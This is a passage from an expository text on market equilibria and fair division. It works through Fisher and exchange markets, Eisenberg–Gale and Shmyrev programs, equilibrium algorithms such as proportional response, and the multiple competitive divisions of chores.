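In an exchange economy, agents' budgets depend on the prices. Suppose agent 1 owns a, and agent 2 owns b and c. At prices of 1, 1 and 1/2, agent 1 sells a to agent 2 and buys b, which leads to utilities of (3, 3). The agents' incomes are 1 and 3/2, and the outcome maximizes $U_1U_2^{3/2}$. So the theorem still describes the equilibrium, but we need the prices to know which product to maximize. We know the agents' relative incomes in advance only when each agent owns the same fraction of every good.

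Strongly polynomial algorithms exist for linear utilities even in this kind of trade, but Liu and colleagues list hardness results for other utilities that are homogeneous of degree one. Finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some CES utilities with an elasticity below 1/2. With fixed-proportion utilities, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem in FIXP, a class of fixed-point problems whose solutions can be irrational numbers. So without fixed budgets, homogeneity does not guarantee that an equilibrium is easy to compute.

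### One room each

Students assigned to dormitory rooms need exactly one room each. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proposed giving each student one unit of artificial money to buy chances of getting the rooms. Each student's chances must add up to 1, and a lottery then assigns the rooms with those chances. Nobody prefers another student's chances to their own. The lottery is also efficient, provided that students with several best bundles buy the cheapest.

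The requirement that each student's chances add up to 1 breaks homogeneity, because a student can't use twice a bundle. Suppose two students both prefer room A to room B. Student 1 values them at 1 and 0, and student 2 at 2 and 1. At prices of 2 and 0, each buys half a chance of A. If student 1 gets A with probability $q$, the Nash product is $q(2-q)$, which is largest at $q=1$, when student 1 gets A for certain. Subtracting 1 from both of student 2's values would leave that student's choices between lotteries unchanged, but the product would then be largest at $q=1/2$.

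In this example, student 2 values the other room twice as much as their own. Panageas and colleagues cite a result by Tröbst and Vazirani showing that this ratio never exceeds two when we maximize the product. Polynomial-time algorithms can also find an efficient lottery with nearly this guarantee.

Finding the prices is much harder. A strongly polynomial algorithm exists if each student assigns at most two different values to the rooms. *Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme* (2021) proved that finding a sufficiently accurate approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard when students can assign up to four values. In October 2026, Panageas and colleagues settled the remaining case of three values. They proved hardness for 0, 1 and any fixed fraction in between, even when all the students use the same three values.

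These results require the error to shrink as the number of students grows. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves hardness for a small constant error as well, assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. The proof does not need the conjecture for a version in which students may not buy chances at rooms that have a positive price but are worthless to them.

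### Indivisible goods

When nobody can split the goods or use a lottery, market-clearing prices may not exist. Suppose two people have equal budgets, and each values a house at 100 and a painting at 1. Both want the house if its price is within their budget, and neither can buy it if the price is higher.

Maximizing the Nash product still gives one person the house and the other the painting. Caragiannis and colleagues (2019) proved that if utilities are additive, maximizing the product makes the allocation *envy-free up to one good*, meaning that any envy disappears if we ignore one suitable item in the envied bundle.

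For positive utilities, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that person $i$ would still envy person $k$ after the removal of any one item from $k$'s bundle. Among the items in that bundle that $i$ values, we give $i$ the one with the smallest ratio of $k$'s value to $i$'s value. The fraction of utility that $k$ loses is at most the item's share of $i$'s value for $k$'s original bundle. Even with the item, $i$'s utility is below $i$'s value for that original bundle, so the item makes up a larger fraction of $i$'s new utility than of $k$'s old one. The transfer therefore raises the product, which is impossible if the product was already at its maximum. In the example, the person with the painting stops envying the other if we ignore the house, but this is a weak guarantee because the house is nearly all of the value.

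The Eisenberg–Gale program can also be a poor guide to allocations of whole items. If the two people could share the house and the painting, each would have a utility of 50.5, but the best geometric mean with whole items is $\sqrt{100\times 1} = 10$. The gap grows without limit as the house becomes more valuable. In *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare*, Cole, Devanur and colleagues (2016) therefore study a market with divisible goods in which buyers can spend at most one unit of money in total on each good. In the example, the painting costs 1 and the house 100, and only a hundredth of the house is sold. The geometric mean of these prices is 10, which equals the best mean with whole items. They prove that an algorithm based on this market always finds an allocation of whole items whose geometric mean is at least half the largest possible.

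## Computing the competitive division of goods

Algorithms for the competitive division of goods differ in accuracy and in how their running time grows. An *approximate* algorithm comes within a chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the answer, in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Doubling the number of correct digits therefore multiplies the number of steps by at most a fixed factor. An exact *polynomial-time* algorithm finds the exact answer, but may need more steps when the values and budgets have more digits. A *strongly polynomial* algorithm is also exact, but its number of steps is at most polynomial in the numbers of people and goods, however many digits the values and budgets have.

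General convex optimization methods can find an approximate solution. The Eisenberg–Gale program maximizes a concave function under linear constraints, so every local maximum is also a global maximum. Jain and colleagues use the ellipsoid method, which encloses the solution in successively smaller ellipsoids, or interior-point methods, which follow a path through the interior of the feasible set.

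Strongly polynomial algorithms are much rarer. Under the definition in Végh (2011), *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for a Class of Minimum-Cost Flow Problems*, such an algorithm may only add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare, and the fractions it produces must stay reasonably short. Without the limit on length, an algorithm could do a huge computation in a few steps. Starting from 2 and squaring fifty times, for example, gives a number with about $10^{15}$ binary digits. Végh notes that for some convex problems no strongly polynomial algorithm can find even an approximate answer, so convexity alone does not explain why competitive divisions of goods are so easy to compute.

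### Why the answer consists of fractions

When utilities are linear and all values and budgets are rational, the equilibrium prices are also rational, even though the Eisenberg–Gale program contains logarithms. In the running example, the program's maximum value is $\log 9$, which is irrational, but the prices are 2/3, 1 and 1/3.

To see why, suppose we already know who buys which goods, and draw a line from each person to every good they buy. If person $i$ buys both $j$ and $k$, the two goods must give the same utility per unit of money, so

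$$u_{ij}\,p_k = u_{ik}\,p_j.$$

In each connected part of the drawing, the prices must also add up to the budgets. In the example, agent 1 buys only b, so $p_b = 1$. Agent 2 buys a and c, so $2p_c = p_a$ and $p_a + p_c = 1$, which gives $p_a = 2/3$ and $p_c = 1/3$. We can then solve for the payments, since each agent's payments add up to their budget and the payments for each good add up to its price. If the drawing has no loops, these equations have only one solution.

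All the equations are linear with rational coefficients, so their solution is rational. The logarithm adds no nonlinear terms because each person compares goods only with one another, and $B_i/U_i$ cancels from the comparison.

This also lets us turn an approximate answer into an exact one. Suppose all values are whole numbers. Let $N$ be the number of people plus the number of goods, and let $L$ be the largest value. In *Improved Algorithms for Computing Fisher's Market Clearing Prices*, Orlin (2010) proves that when there is only one equilibrium allocation, every positive payment is larger than the smallest budget divided by $NL^N$. In the example this is 1/1215. If we know every payment to within 1/2430, we can tell which ones are zero and then solve the linear equations exactly. When there are several equilibrium allocations, Orlin changes the values by infinitesimal amounts to select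 one.

Other utilities in the Eisenberg–Gale family do not always have rational solutions. Suppose that three people with budgets of 1 share one unit each of bread and wine. One wants only bread, another wants only wine, and the third wants exactly two units of wine with every unit of bread. If bread costs $p$, wine costs $3-p$, and bread sells out when

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p + 2(3-p)} = 1.$$

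This simplifies to $p^2 - 6p + 6 = 0$, so bread costs $3-\sqrt3$ and wine costs $\sqrt3$. An algorithm that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides cannot produce these prices exactly.

### Raising prices until the goods sell out

Devanur, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008), in *Market equilibrium via a primal-dual algorithm for a convex program*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm designed to compute the exact equilibrium. It is a *primal–dual* algorithm, which means that it adjusts allocations and prices in turn. (Orlin thinks Eisenberg and Gale deserve credit for the first polynomial-time algorithm of any kind, since the ellipsoid method solves their program.) The basic version works like this:

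1. Start with prices so low that every buyer could afford all the goods. Link each buyer to the goods that give them the most utility per unit of money. If nobody has a link to some good, lower its price until somebody does.
2. Raise all the prices in the same proportion, which preserves the links, until some set of goods costs exactly as much as the combined budgets of the buyers who have links to it. These goods are now sold out. Freeze their prices, and set those buyers aside.
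3. Keep raising the other prices. As the remaining goods become more expensive, one of the remaining buyers may find a frozen good equally good value. Add this link and unfreeze the goods and buyers that it connects to the rest.
4. Stop when every buyer has spent their whole budget.

With many goods, there are too many sets to check one by one in step 2. A *maximum-flow* computation avoids this by treating money as water in a network of pipes. A pipe runs from a source to each good, with capacity equal to the good's price. Pipes of unlimited capacity run from each good to the buyers linked to it, and a pipe runs from each buyer to a drain, with capacity equal to the buyer's budget. If the largest possible flow fills all the pipes into the goods, the buyers can pay for everything. By a classical theorem, the flow falls short exactly when some set of goods costs more than the combined budgets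 of the buyers linked to it, and the computation also finds such a set.

In the running example, we can start with a price of 1/3 for every good. Agent 1 has a link to b and agent 2 to a. Nobody has a link to c, so its price falls to 1/6, where it gives agent 2 as much utility per unit of money as a. All three prices then double, to 2/3 for a and b and 1/3 for c. Now a and c together cost 1, which is agent 2's budget, so their prices freeze. The price of b keeps rising until it reaches 1, agent 1's budget, and the algorithm stops at the equilibrium prices.

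If agent 1 has a budget of 2, the algorithm needs step 3. When the price of b reaches 1, agent 1 still has money, and c has just become as good value for them as b. The new link from agent 1 to c connects all the goods and both agents, so all three prices rise together. As they rise, agent 2 moves all their money from c to a, and agent 1 buys c. The prices of a, b and c stop at 1, 3/2 and 1/2, when they add up to the total budget of 3.

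This basic version might take a very large number of tiny price rises. To prevent this, Devanur and colleagues choose the flow that spreads the unspent money as evenly as possible, and raise prices for the buyers who have the most left. They can then show that the sum of the squares of the unspent amounts falls quickly. Orlin gives the resulting bound on the number of steps as a constant times

$$N^8\log L + N^7\log B_{\max},$$

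where $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget. This is polynomial but still enormous: for fifty people and fifty goods, $N^8$ is $10^{16}$. The logarithms count digits, so the algorithm is not strongly polynomial.

### Removing the dependence on digits

Orlin's algorithm handles money in coins of size $\Delta$. It picks a buyer with an unspent coin and raises the prices of the goods this buyer wants. It also raises the prices of goods that the current buyers of those goods would be equally happy to switch to, and so on along a chain. When one of these goods has room for a coin, the algorithm moves coins along the chain so that the first buyer can spend theirs. After at most $N$ such moves, no buyer has a whole coin unspent, and the algorithm halves the coin size.

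The algorithm can use the coins to find out who buys what before the payments are exact. While the coins have size $\Delta$, each payment changes by at most $N\Delta$. This limit halves with each new coin size, so the total change from the start of this stage is at most $2N\Delta$. A payment of $3N\Delta$ or more can therefore never fall to zero. Once the algorithm has identified all the positive payments, it solves the linear equations and stops. This reduces the factor $N^8$ in the earlier bound to $N^4$.

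The number of halvings can still depend on the number of digits in the values. Orlin shows this with a single buyer who has a budget of 1 and values two goods at $2^K$ and 1. The second good has a price of $1/(2^K+1)$, so the payment for it becomes large compared with the coins only after more than $K$ halvings. Adding a digit to the first value therefore adds halvings, even though there are still only one buyer and two goods.

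To avoid the wait, Orlin's strongly polynomial algorithm sometimes jumps to much smaller coins. In the example, it has already identified that the buyer pays for the first good. It raises both prices together, in the ratio $2^K$ to 1, until the unspent money is only a multiple of the smaller price that depends on $N$ but not on $K$. A few more halvings are then enough. In general, the algorithm identifies a new positive payment after a number of halvings proportional to $\log N$. Because there are no loops, at most $N-1$ payments are positive. The total number of steps is at most a constant times $N^4\log N$, whatever the values and budgets are.

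### Prices as an upper bound

Prices can also tell us how large the Nash product could possibly be. At given prices, a unit of utility costs person $i$ at least

$$\beta_i = \min_j \frac{p_j}{u_{ij}}.$$

If $i$'s bundle in some allocation costs $c_i$, then $U_i \leq c_i/\beta_i$. The logarithm lies below its tangent lines, so $\log c_i \leq \log B_i + (c_i - B_i)/B_i$. Combining the two inequalities gives

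$$B_i\log U_i \;\leq\; B_i\log\frac{B_i}{\beta_i} + c_i - B_i.$$

Now add up over all the people, and let $B$ again be the sum of their budgets. Their bundles together cost at most $\sum_j p_j$, so

$$\sum_i B_i\log U_i \;\leq\; \Bigl(\sum_j p_j - B\Bigr) + \sum_i B_i\log\frac{B_i}{\beta_i}.$$

This holds for every allocation and all positive prices. At an equilibrium the two sides are equal, because everyone spends exactly $B_i$ at the best available rate and all the goods sell. Equilibrium prices therefore make the right-hand side as small as possible. If we leave out the constants, they solve the *dual* of the Eisenberg–Gale program:

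$$\text{minimize}\quad \sum_j p_j - \sum_i B_i\log\Bigl(\min_j \frac{p_j}{u_{ij}}\Bigr).$$

Devanur, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *New Convex Programs for Fisher's Market Model and its Generalizations*, derive this program and remark that an intuitive explanation would be interesting. One possible explanation uses the utility each buyer hopes to get at the current prices, which is $B_i/\beta_i$ for person $i$. If the prices add up to the total budget, the right-hand side of the bound is the logarithm of the weighted product of these utilities. When each good costs 2/3, agent 1 hopes for 4.5 and agent 2 hopes for 3. The product is 13.5, but no allocation has a product above 9. At the equilibrium prices, each agent hopes for 3, which the goods can just provide.

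The dual also explains a much older idea about markets. Léon Walras imagined a process of *tâtonnement*, or groping, in which prices rise for goods in excess demand and fall for goods in excess supply. Suppose that the price of good $j$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The sum of the prices rises by $\varepsilon$. If person $i$ spends all their money on $j$, then $\beta_i$ rises by the fraction $\varepsilon/p_j$, so the objective falls by $\varepsilon B_i/p_j$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the amount of $j$ that $i$ demands. Altogether, the objective changes by

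$$\varepsilon\,(1 - \text{total demand for } j).$$

The slope of the objective in the direction of $p_j$ is therefore the excess supply of good $j$. *Gradient descent*, the standard method of taking a small step in the direction in which a function falls fastest, raises the price of $j$ when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand, as in Walras's process. When every good costs 2/3, the demands for a, b and c are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. With a step size of 0.1, each price changes by 0.1 times the good's excess demand, so the prices become about 0.72, 0.72 and 0.57.

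With linear utilities, this process has trouble converging. At the equilibrium prices, agent 2 is indifferent between a and c, so the prices don't determine how agent 2 divides the money between them. If a becomes slightly more expensive, agent 2 wants to spend everything on c, which is enough to buy three units. Steps of a fixed size keep overshooting, so they have to shrink over time.

When there are many more goods than people, the dual can be made much smaller by searching over only the $\beta_i$, one number per person. This is enough because the lowest prices consistent with given $\beta_i$ are $p_j = \max_i \beta_iu_{ij}$. Gao and Kroer (2020), in *Infinite-Dimensional Fisher Market and Tractable Fair Division*, prove that exactly one list of these numbers is optimal, even with a continuum of items. This covers cake-cutting, where people value parts of a cake differently, and is also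 a convenient model of internet advertising, where the number of items is huge. For such markets, they propose a method that updates the $\beta_i$ from randomly sampled items instead of using every item in each step.

### A program for spending

If we replace the prices in the dual with their logarithms and take the dual again, the result is not the Eisenberg–Gale program but one that V. I. Shmyrev published in 2009. Its variables are the payments $b_{ij}$ that each person makes for each good:

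$$\text{maximize}\quad \sum_{i,j} b_{ij}\,\log\frac{u_{ij}}{p_j},$$

where $p_j = \sum_i b_{ij}$, each person's payments add up to $B_i$, and no payment is negative. Person $i$ receives the share $x_{ij} = b_{ij}/p_j$ of good $j$, as at the racetrack.

The constraints in Shmyrev's program ensure that the goods sell out, as in the Eisenberg–Gale program, and also that people spend their budgets, which we had to prove before. We still have to prove that people buy only the goods that give them the most utility per unit of money. If person $i$ pays a little more for good $j$, the objective changes at the rate $\log(u_{ij}/p_j) - 1$. Moving money from one good to another therefore raises the objective whenever the second good gives $i$ more utility per unit of money. At the maximum, no such move is possible, so everyone buys only the goods that are best value to them. In the example, the objective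 is about 1.41 if both agents spend 1/3 on each good, and reaches its maximum of $\log 9$, about 2.20, at the equilibrium.

To limit how much money each good can take in, as in the market that Cole and colleagues use to allocate whole items, we only need to add an upper limit to each $p_j$, which now stands for the money spent on the good instead of its price. Devanur and colleagues prove that the spending on each good is still unique, although the prices may not be. For example, if there is one buyer with a budget of 1 and one good that can take in at most 1, any price from 1 upwards is an equilibrium price, and the buyer receives less of the good when the price is higher.

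Shmyrev's constraints describe a flow of money from buyers to goods, so Végh treated the market as a *minimum-cost flow* problem, in which the cost of sending money along each arc of a network is a convex function of the amount. His algorithm also works with smaller and smaller units, and it keeps a list of arcs that must carry money in the optimal solution. From time to time, it assumes the list is complete, solves the resulting equations and measures how far the result is from optimal. If the error is small enough, it continues from that result with much smaller units. Otherwise, it carries on as before. For linear markets, the algorithm takes about as many steps as Orlin's. It also works for buyers whose interest in a good declines as they spend more on it, and it was the first strongly polynomial algorithm for that case.

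Devanur, Garg and Végh (2016), in *A Rational Convex Program for Linear Arrow-Debreu Markets*, also credit these simple flow constraints for the strongly polynomial algorithms. They use both the dual and Shmyrev's program for exchange economies, where incomes depend on prices. Their program treats incomes as variables and minimizes the gap between the dual's upper bound and Shmyrev's objective. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when everyone buys only the goods that are best value to them. A solver can therefore recognize an equilibrium by a gap of zero, without knowing in advance which weighted product of utilities the equilibrium maximizes. The program also shows that these economies, too, have at least one rational equilibrium when the values are rational.

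### Proportional response

Buyers can also find the equilibrium without a central computer. In *proportional response*, each buyer divides their budget into bids, and each good goes to its bidders in proportion to what they bid. In the next round, everyone divides their budget again in proportion to the utility that each good has just given them:

$$b_{ij}^{\text{new}} = B_i\,\frac{u_{ij}x_{ij}}{U_i}.$$

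Wu and Zhang introduced the rule in 2007 for computers that trade bandwidth with one another, and Zhang later applied it to Fisher markets.

In the running example, suppose that both agents start by bidding 1/3 on each good. Every price is 2/3, and each agent gets half of everything. Agent 1 gets utilities of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 from the three goods, so agent 1's new bids are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Agent 2 gets 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and bids 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The new prices are the sums of these bids, and the process continues as follows:

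| Rounds of re-bidding | Price of a | Price of b | Price of c | Agent 1's share of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.450 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.873 | 0.400 | 0.390 |
| 10 | 0.705 | 0.948 | 0.347 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 0.670 | 0.995 | 0.335 | 0.015 |
| Equilibrium | 0.667 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |

The new bid is person $i$'s claim on the good, $B_iu_{ij}/U_i$, multiplied by the share $i$ already has. The old bid was the price multiplied by the same share. So each bid grows when the claim is above the price and shrinks when it is below. When the bids stop changing, everyone's claim on each good they hold equals its price, as the first-order conditions require. All the starting bids should be positive, because a bid of zero stays at zero.

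The table also shows that the process is slow for c. After ten rounds, agent 1 has less than 0.02% of a but still has 15% of c. The two agents' claims on c are equal at the equilibrium, so agent 1's bid on c shrinks by a smaller and smaller fraction each round as the prices approach equilibrium. After $t$ rounds, agent 1's share of c is roughly $1.5/t$. If agent 2 valued c at 1.1 instead of 1, the claims would not be equal, and agent 1's bid on c would eventually fall by about 6% in every round.

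Birnbaum, Devanur and Xiao (2011), in *New Convex Programs and Distributed Algorithms for Fisher Markets*, discovered why the rule works. It is a form of gradient descent on Shmyrev's program, called *mirror descent*. In each round, mirror descent approximates the objective by a linear function and maximizes this function minus a penalty for moving too far from the current bids. If the penalty is the relative entropy, $\sum b^{\text{new}}_{ij}\log(b^{\text{new}}_{ij}/b_{ij})$, the solution is to multiply each bid by the exponential of its slope and then rescale each buyer's bids to fit the budget. The slope is $\log(u_{ij}/p_j) - 1$, so the new bids are proportional to

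$$b_{ij}\,\frac{u_{ij}}{p_j} = u_{ij}x_{ij},$$

which is the proportional-response rule.

This implies that after $t$ rounds the objective is within $D/t$ of its maximum, where $D$ is the relative entropy between the equilibrium bids and the starting bids. If the budgets add up to 1 and everyone starts with equal bids on $m$ goods, $D$ is at most $\log m$, so the bound is at most $14/t$ even with a million goods. For our two agents, $D$ is about 1.56, so the bound after ten rounds is about 0.156, while the actual gap is about 0.003. Zhang had already proved that the bids come close to equilibrium at some point, and Birnbaum and colleagues showed that they also stay close.

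Proportional response has practical advantages over tâtonnement. It requires no step size, and buyers need to know only the prices of the goods they want. The bids also determine the allocation, so agent 2 always knows how to divide the money between a and c. However, this proof applies only if the buyers update their bids at the same time.

Researchers have since extended the rule to many other utilities. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (Tao and Zheng, 2025) cites convergence results for all CES utilities and 2025 results for *gross substitutes*, where a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. It adds a result for a class of complements, goods that people want to use together. The method swaps the roles of prices and quantities to turn a market for private goods into one for public goods, which everyone enjoys at once.

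Suppose that the three people in the bread and wine example pool their budgets to fund two public projects. One values only the first project, another values only the second, and the third values a unit of money spent on the second project twice as much as a unit spent on the first. The spending that maximizes the product of their utilities is $3-\sqrt3$ on the first project and $\sqrt3$ on the second. These amounts equal the prices of bread and wine in the earlier example. So even with linear utilities, the best division of a budget between public goods can involve irrational amounts.

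### Very large markets

In a market with very many buyers and goods, such as online advertising, the method with the best theoretical guarantee may not be the most practical. Gao and Kroer rule out interior-point methods at this scale because every step requires solving a very large system of linear equations. The known polynomial-time algorithms that work with exact prices also take too long per step. *First-order methods*, which use only the slopes of the objective, take many more steps, but each step is fast. If each buyer values only a few of the goods, the time per step depends on the number of positive values rather than the total number of buyer-good pairs.

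Proportional response is one such method. Another is *projected gradient*, which changes the shares in proportion to people's claims on the goods and then moves to the nearest feasible allocation. Gao and Kroer prove that for linear utilities its error shrinks by at least a constant factor with each step. This factor depends on the market and can be close to 1, but the number of steps needed grows only in proportion to the number of correct digits. The bound for proportional response is weaker, since ten times the accuracy may take ten times as many rounds.

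Starting from the equal split with a step size of 1, projected gradient assigns all of a to agent 2 and all of b to agent 1 after two steps. From then on, agent 1's share of c falls by about 11% per step. After ten steps, agent 1 has about 15% of c, the same as under proportional response. After 100 steps, agent 1 has less than 0.001% of c, compared with 1.5% under proportional response. Gao and Kroer found a similar pattern in their experiments, where proportional response quickly gave a good approximation but projected gradient could be much faster when the answer had to be very accurate.

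## Why bads have many competitive divisions

Now suppose that a, b and c are chores. The two agents have to do all of them but can share each one in any proportion. The numbers in the table are now the disutilities $d_{ij}$ that agent $i$ gets from doing all of chore $j$, so agent $i$'s total disutility is $D_i = \sum_j d_{ij}x_{ij}$.

In the goods market, people have a unit of artificial money to spend. In the chore market, they have to earn it. A competitive division of chores consists of a payment $p_j$ for each chore and an allocation such that

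- each person's bundle has the lowest disutility among all the bundles that earn at least 1, that is, with $\sum_j p_jx_{ij} \geq 1$;
- the bundles together cover every chore completely.

Kroer, Mehta and Nan (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores* that anyone earning more than the required 1 could shrink their whole bundle and suffer less. Everyone therefore earns exactly 1, and the payments add up to $n$. With linear disutilities, people take only the chores with the lowest disutility per unit of money, $d_{ij}/p_j$, which Brânzei and Sandomirskiy call "pain per buck".

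A chore that somebody doesn't mind needs a special rule. Suppose agent 2 doesn't mind the first of two chores, and both agents have a disutility of 1 for the second. If each chore pays 1, agent 2 can earn the whole requirement with no disutility, which leaves agent 1 to do the second chore alone. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prevent this by setting the payment for a harmless chore to zero. Agent 2 still does the first chore, but the agents share the second equally. From here on, every $d_{ij}$ is positive.

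A competitive division of chores is envy-free and efficient, and nobody does worse than under an equal split. These guarantees also hold for goods, by the same arguments.

### Four divisions of the same three chores

We can find the efficiency frontier as we did for goods, but agent 1 now takes the items in the reverse order, a, c, b. The corners are (0, 4), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (5, 0). Four profiles on this frontier are competitive:

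| Agent 1 does | Agent 2 does | Disutilities | Payments for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | (1, 2) | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| a, half of c | b, half of c | (1.5, 1.5) | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| a, c | b | (2, 1) | 1/2, 1, 1/2 |
| a, c, a sixth of b | five sixths of b | (2.5, 5/6) | 0.4, 1.2, 0.4 |

In each row, both agents earn exactly 1. In the last row, for instance, agent 1 earns 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 and agent 2 earns five sixths of 1.2. To check that nobody has a better way to earn the money, divide each disutility by the payment:

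| Disutilities | Agent 1's pain per unit of money from a, b, c | Agent 2's |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 6, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5, 4.5, 1.5 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| (2, 1) | 2, 3, 2 | 4, 1, 2 |
| (2.5, 5/6) | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 5, 5/6, 2.5 |

Each agent does only the chores with the lowest number in their list. Each earns one unit of money, so that number is their total disutility.

The agents have conflicting interests in the choice among these divisions. An equal split would give agents 1 and 2 disutilities of 2.5 and 2, respectively. Agent 2 does no better than this in the first division, and agent 1 does no better in the last. The four profiles therefore include both extremes of the range that efficiency and the fair-share guarantee allow.

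Bads can have many competitive divisions partly because people need a fixed sum of money, so they do less of a chore when it pays more. In the third division, agent 2 does b for a payment of 1. If this payment rises to 1.1 and the other two fall to 0.45, agent 2 needs to do only about 0.91 of b. Agent 1 still prefers a and c, so the rest of b remains undone. The natural response is to raise the payment for b again, but then agent 2 does even less of it. This continues until b pays 1.2 and agent 1 becomes willing to do the remaining sixth, which gives the fourth division. If the payment for b instead falls below 1, agent 2 offers to do more of b than there is, and the payment keeps falling until it reaches 2/3 and agent 2 is equally willing to do c, which gives the second division.

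In the goods market, a rise in the price of b would leave some of b unsold and bring the price back down. *Tâtonnement Dynamics for Fisher Markets with Chores* (2025) reports that prices in linear goods markets are globally stable, while a chore market can have both stable and unstable equilibria.

### The step that fails

The short proof for goods compared the equilibrium with an arbitrary other allocation. Let us try the same with chores. Let $D_i$ be the disutilities in a competitive division, and $D'_i$ those in any other allocation $x'$ that covers all the chores. Person $i$ suffers at least $D_i$ for every unit of money earned, so

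$$D'_i \;\geq\; D_i\sum_j p_jx'_{ij}.$$

Dividing by $D_i$ and adding up over all the people gives

$$\sum_i\frac{D'_i}{D_i} \;\geq\; \sum_j p_j \;=\; n.$$

So far, only the direction of the inequality has changed. For goods, the arithmetic mean of the ratios was at most 1, so their geometric mean was too. For chores, the arithmetic mean is at least 1, but the geometric mean can still be above or below 1.

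The product of disutilities can rise or fall. If the agents move from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5), the ratios are 1.5 and 0.75, and the product rises by an eighth. If they move to (0.5, 3), the ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, and the product falls by a quarter. In both cases the ratios add up to at least 2, as required.

The midpoint argument for uniqueness fails at a similar step. The chore profiles (1, 2) and (2, 1) both have a product of 2, and their midpoint has a product of 2.25. This is not a contradiction, because neither profile had to maximize the product.

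The proof with derivatives has the same problem. In the chore market, the people who do a chore are those with the smallest claim on it, $d_{ij}/D_i$, so a small transfer of chores cannot lower $\sum_i\log D_i$ to first order. These are the first-order conditions for a minimum, but the logarithm is concave, so the slope of the sum cannot increase along a straight path, and a sum that is level at first can fall later. At (1.5, 1.5), giving either agent a little more of c leaves the sum unchanged to first order but still lowers it.

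### Curves that bend the same way

With agent 1's numbers on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical axis, the profiles of all allocations that hand out a, b and c completely form a hexagon with corners (0, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2), (5, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the items are goods, the efficiency frontier is the upper right boundary of the hexagon, and if they are chores, it is the lower left boundary. Swapping the agents' bundles rotates the profile by 180 degrees around the equal split at (2.5, 2), so the two frontiers have the same shape and differ only in how they lie relative to the origin.

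The curves along which the product is constant bulge towards the origin. The goods frontier bulges away from the origin, so it touches the curve with the largest feasible product only once. The chore frontier bulges towards the origin, like the curves, so it can touch them at several points.

Along the chore frontier from (0, 4), the product rises from 0 to 2 at (1, 2) and to 2.25 at (1.5, 1.5). It then falls to 2 at (2, 1), rises to about 2.08 at (2.5, 5/6), and falls to 0 at (5, 0). So two of the competitive profiles, (1.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 5/6), are local maxima along the frontier, and (2, 1) is a local minimum. The profile (1, 2) is neither, because the product levels off there, where the first edge of the frontier is tangent to the curve on which the product equals 2, and then rises again.

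### The theorem for bads

At all four profiles, the tangent to the curve doesn't cut into the feasible set. For any number of people, the tangent plane at a profile $D$ consists of the profiles $D'$ for which $\sum_i D'_i/D_i = n$. The profile is a *critical point* of the product if the whole feasible set lies on one side of this plane. When $D$ is efficient, it is the side away from zero, so that

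$$\sum_i\frac{D'_i}{D_i} \;\geq\; n \qquad\text{for every feasible } D'.$$

At (2, 1), for example, the sum is $D'_1/2 + D'_2$. It equals 4, 2.5, 2 and 2.5 at the four corners of the frontier, so it is never below 2. The condition fails at the efficient profile (1.25, 1.75), where the sum for the corner (1, 2) is only about 1.94.

**Theorem** (Bogomolnaia and colleagues, 2017). *A disutility profile is competitive if and only if it lies on the efficiency frontier, gives everyone a positive disutility, and is a critical point of the product of disutilities.*

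We have already proved one direction, that every competitive division is a critical point of the product of disutilities. Everyone has to earn 1, so everyone has a positive disutility. Competitive divisions are also efficient, and the inequality left over from the failed proof is exactly the condition for a critical point.

For the other direction, take an allocation $x$ whose disutilities $D_i$ satisfy the condition.

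1. The allocation minimizes the weighted sum $\sum_i D'_i/D_i$, in which the weights $1/D_i$ stay fixed. Since disutilities are linear, each chore must be in the hands of people for whom $d_{ij}/D_i$ is smallest.
2. Let the payment $p_j$ be this smallest value. Then $p_j = d_{ij}/D_i$ whenever $x_{ij} > 0$, and person $i$ earns
$$\sum_j p_jx_{ij} = \frac{1}{D_i}\sum_j d_{ij}x_{ij} = 1.$$
3. For every chore, $p_j \leq d_{ij}/D_i$, so person $i$ suffers at least $D_i$ per unit of money whatever they do. No bundle that earns 1 is better than the one they have.

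The payment for a chore is the smallest claim on it, as if the job went to the lowest bidder. The formula for goods uses the largest claim instead.

The theorem also holds for other disutilities that are convex and homogeneous of degree one, but step 2 then needs another argument to show that everyone earns the same. Suppose that, at the payments that support the allocation, person $i$ earned 1 and person $j$ earned 2. Halving $i$'s bundle would lower the weighted sum by 1/2 and total earnings by 1/2. Person $j$ could replace the lost earnings by enlarging their own bundle by a quarter, which would raise the sum by only 1/4. The sum would then be smaller with total earnings unchanged. But it was already as small as possible for bundles that earn this total, so these earnings are impossible.

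Brânzei and Sandomirskiy extend the theorem to unequal earning requirements, as when one worker is full-time and another part-time. In the product, each agent's disutility is then raised to the power of that agent's requirement. In their example, agent 1 has disutilities of 1 and 8 for two chores, agent 2 has 1 and 2, and agent 2 must earn twice as much as agent 1. The two competitive profiles are (1, 2) and (3, 1.5), and the first is again a corner that is neither a local maximum nor a local minimum. They also show that any efficient division in which everyone does something is competitive for some earning requirements. For instance, (1.25, 1.75) is competitive if the requirements are 1.25 and 1.75.

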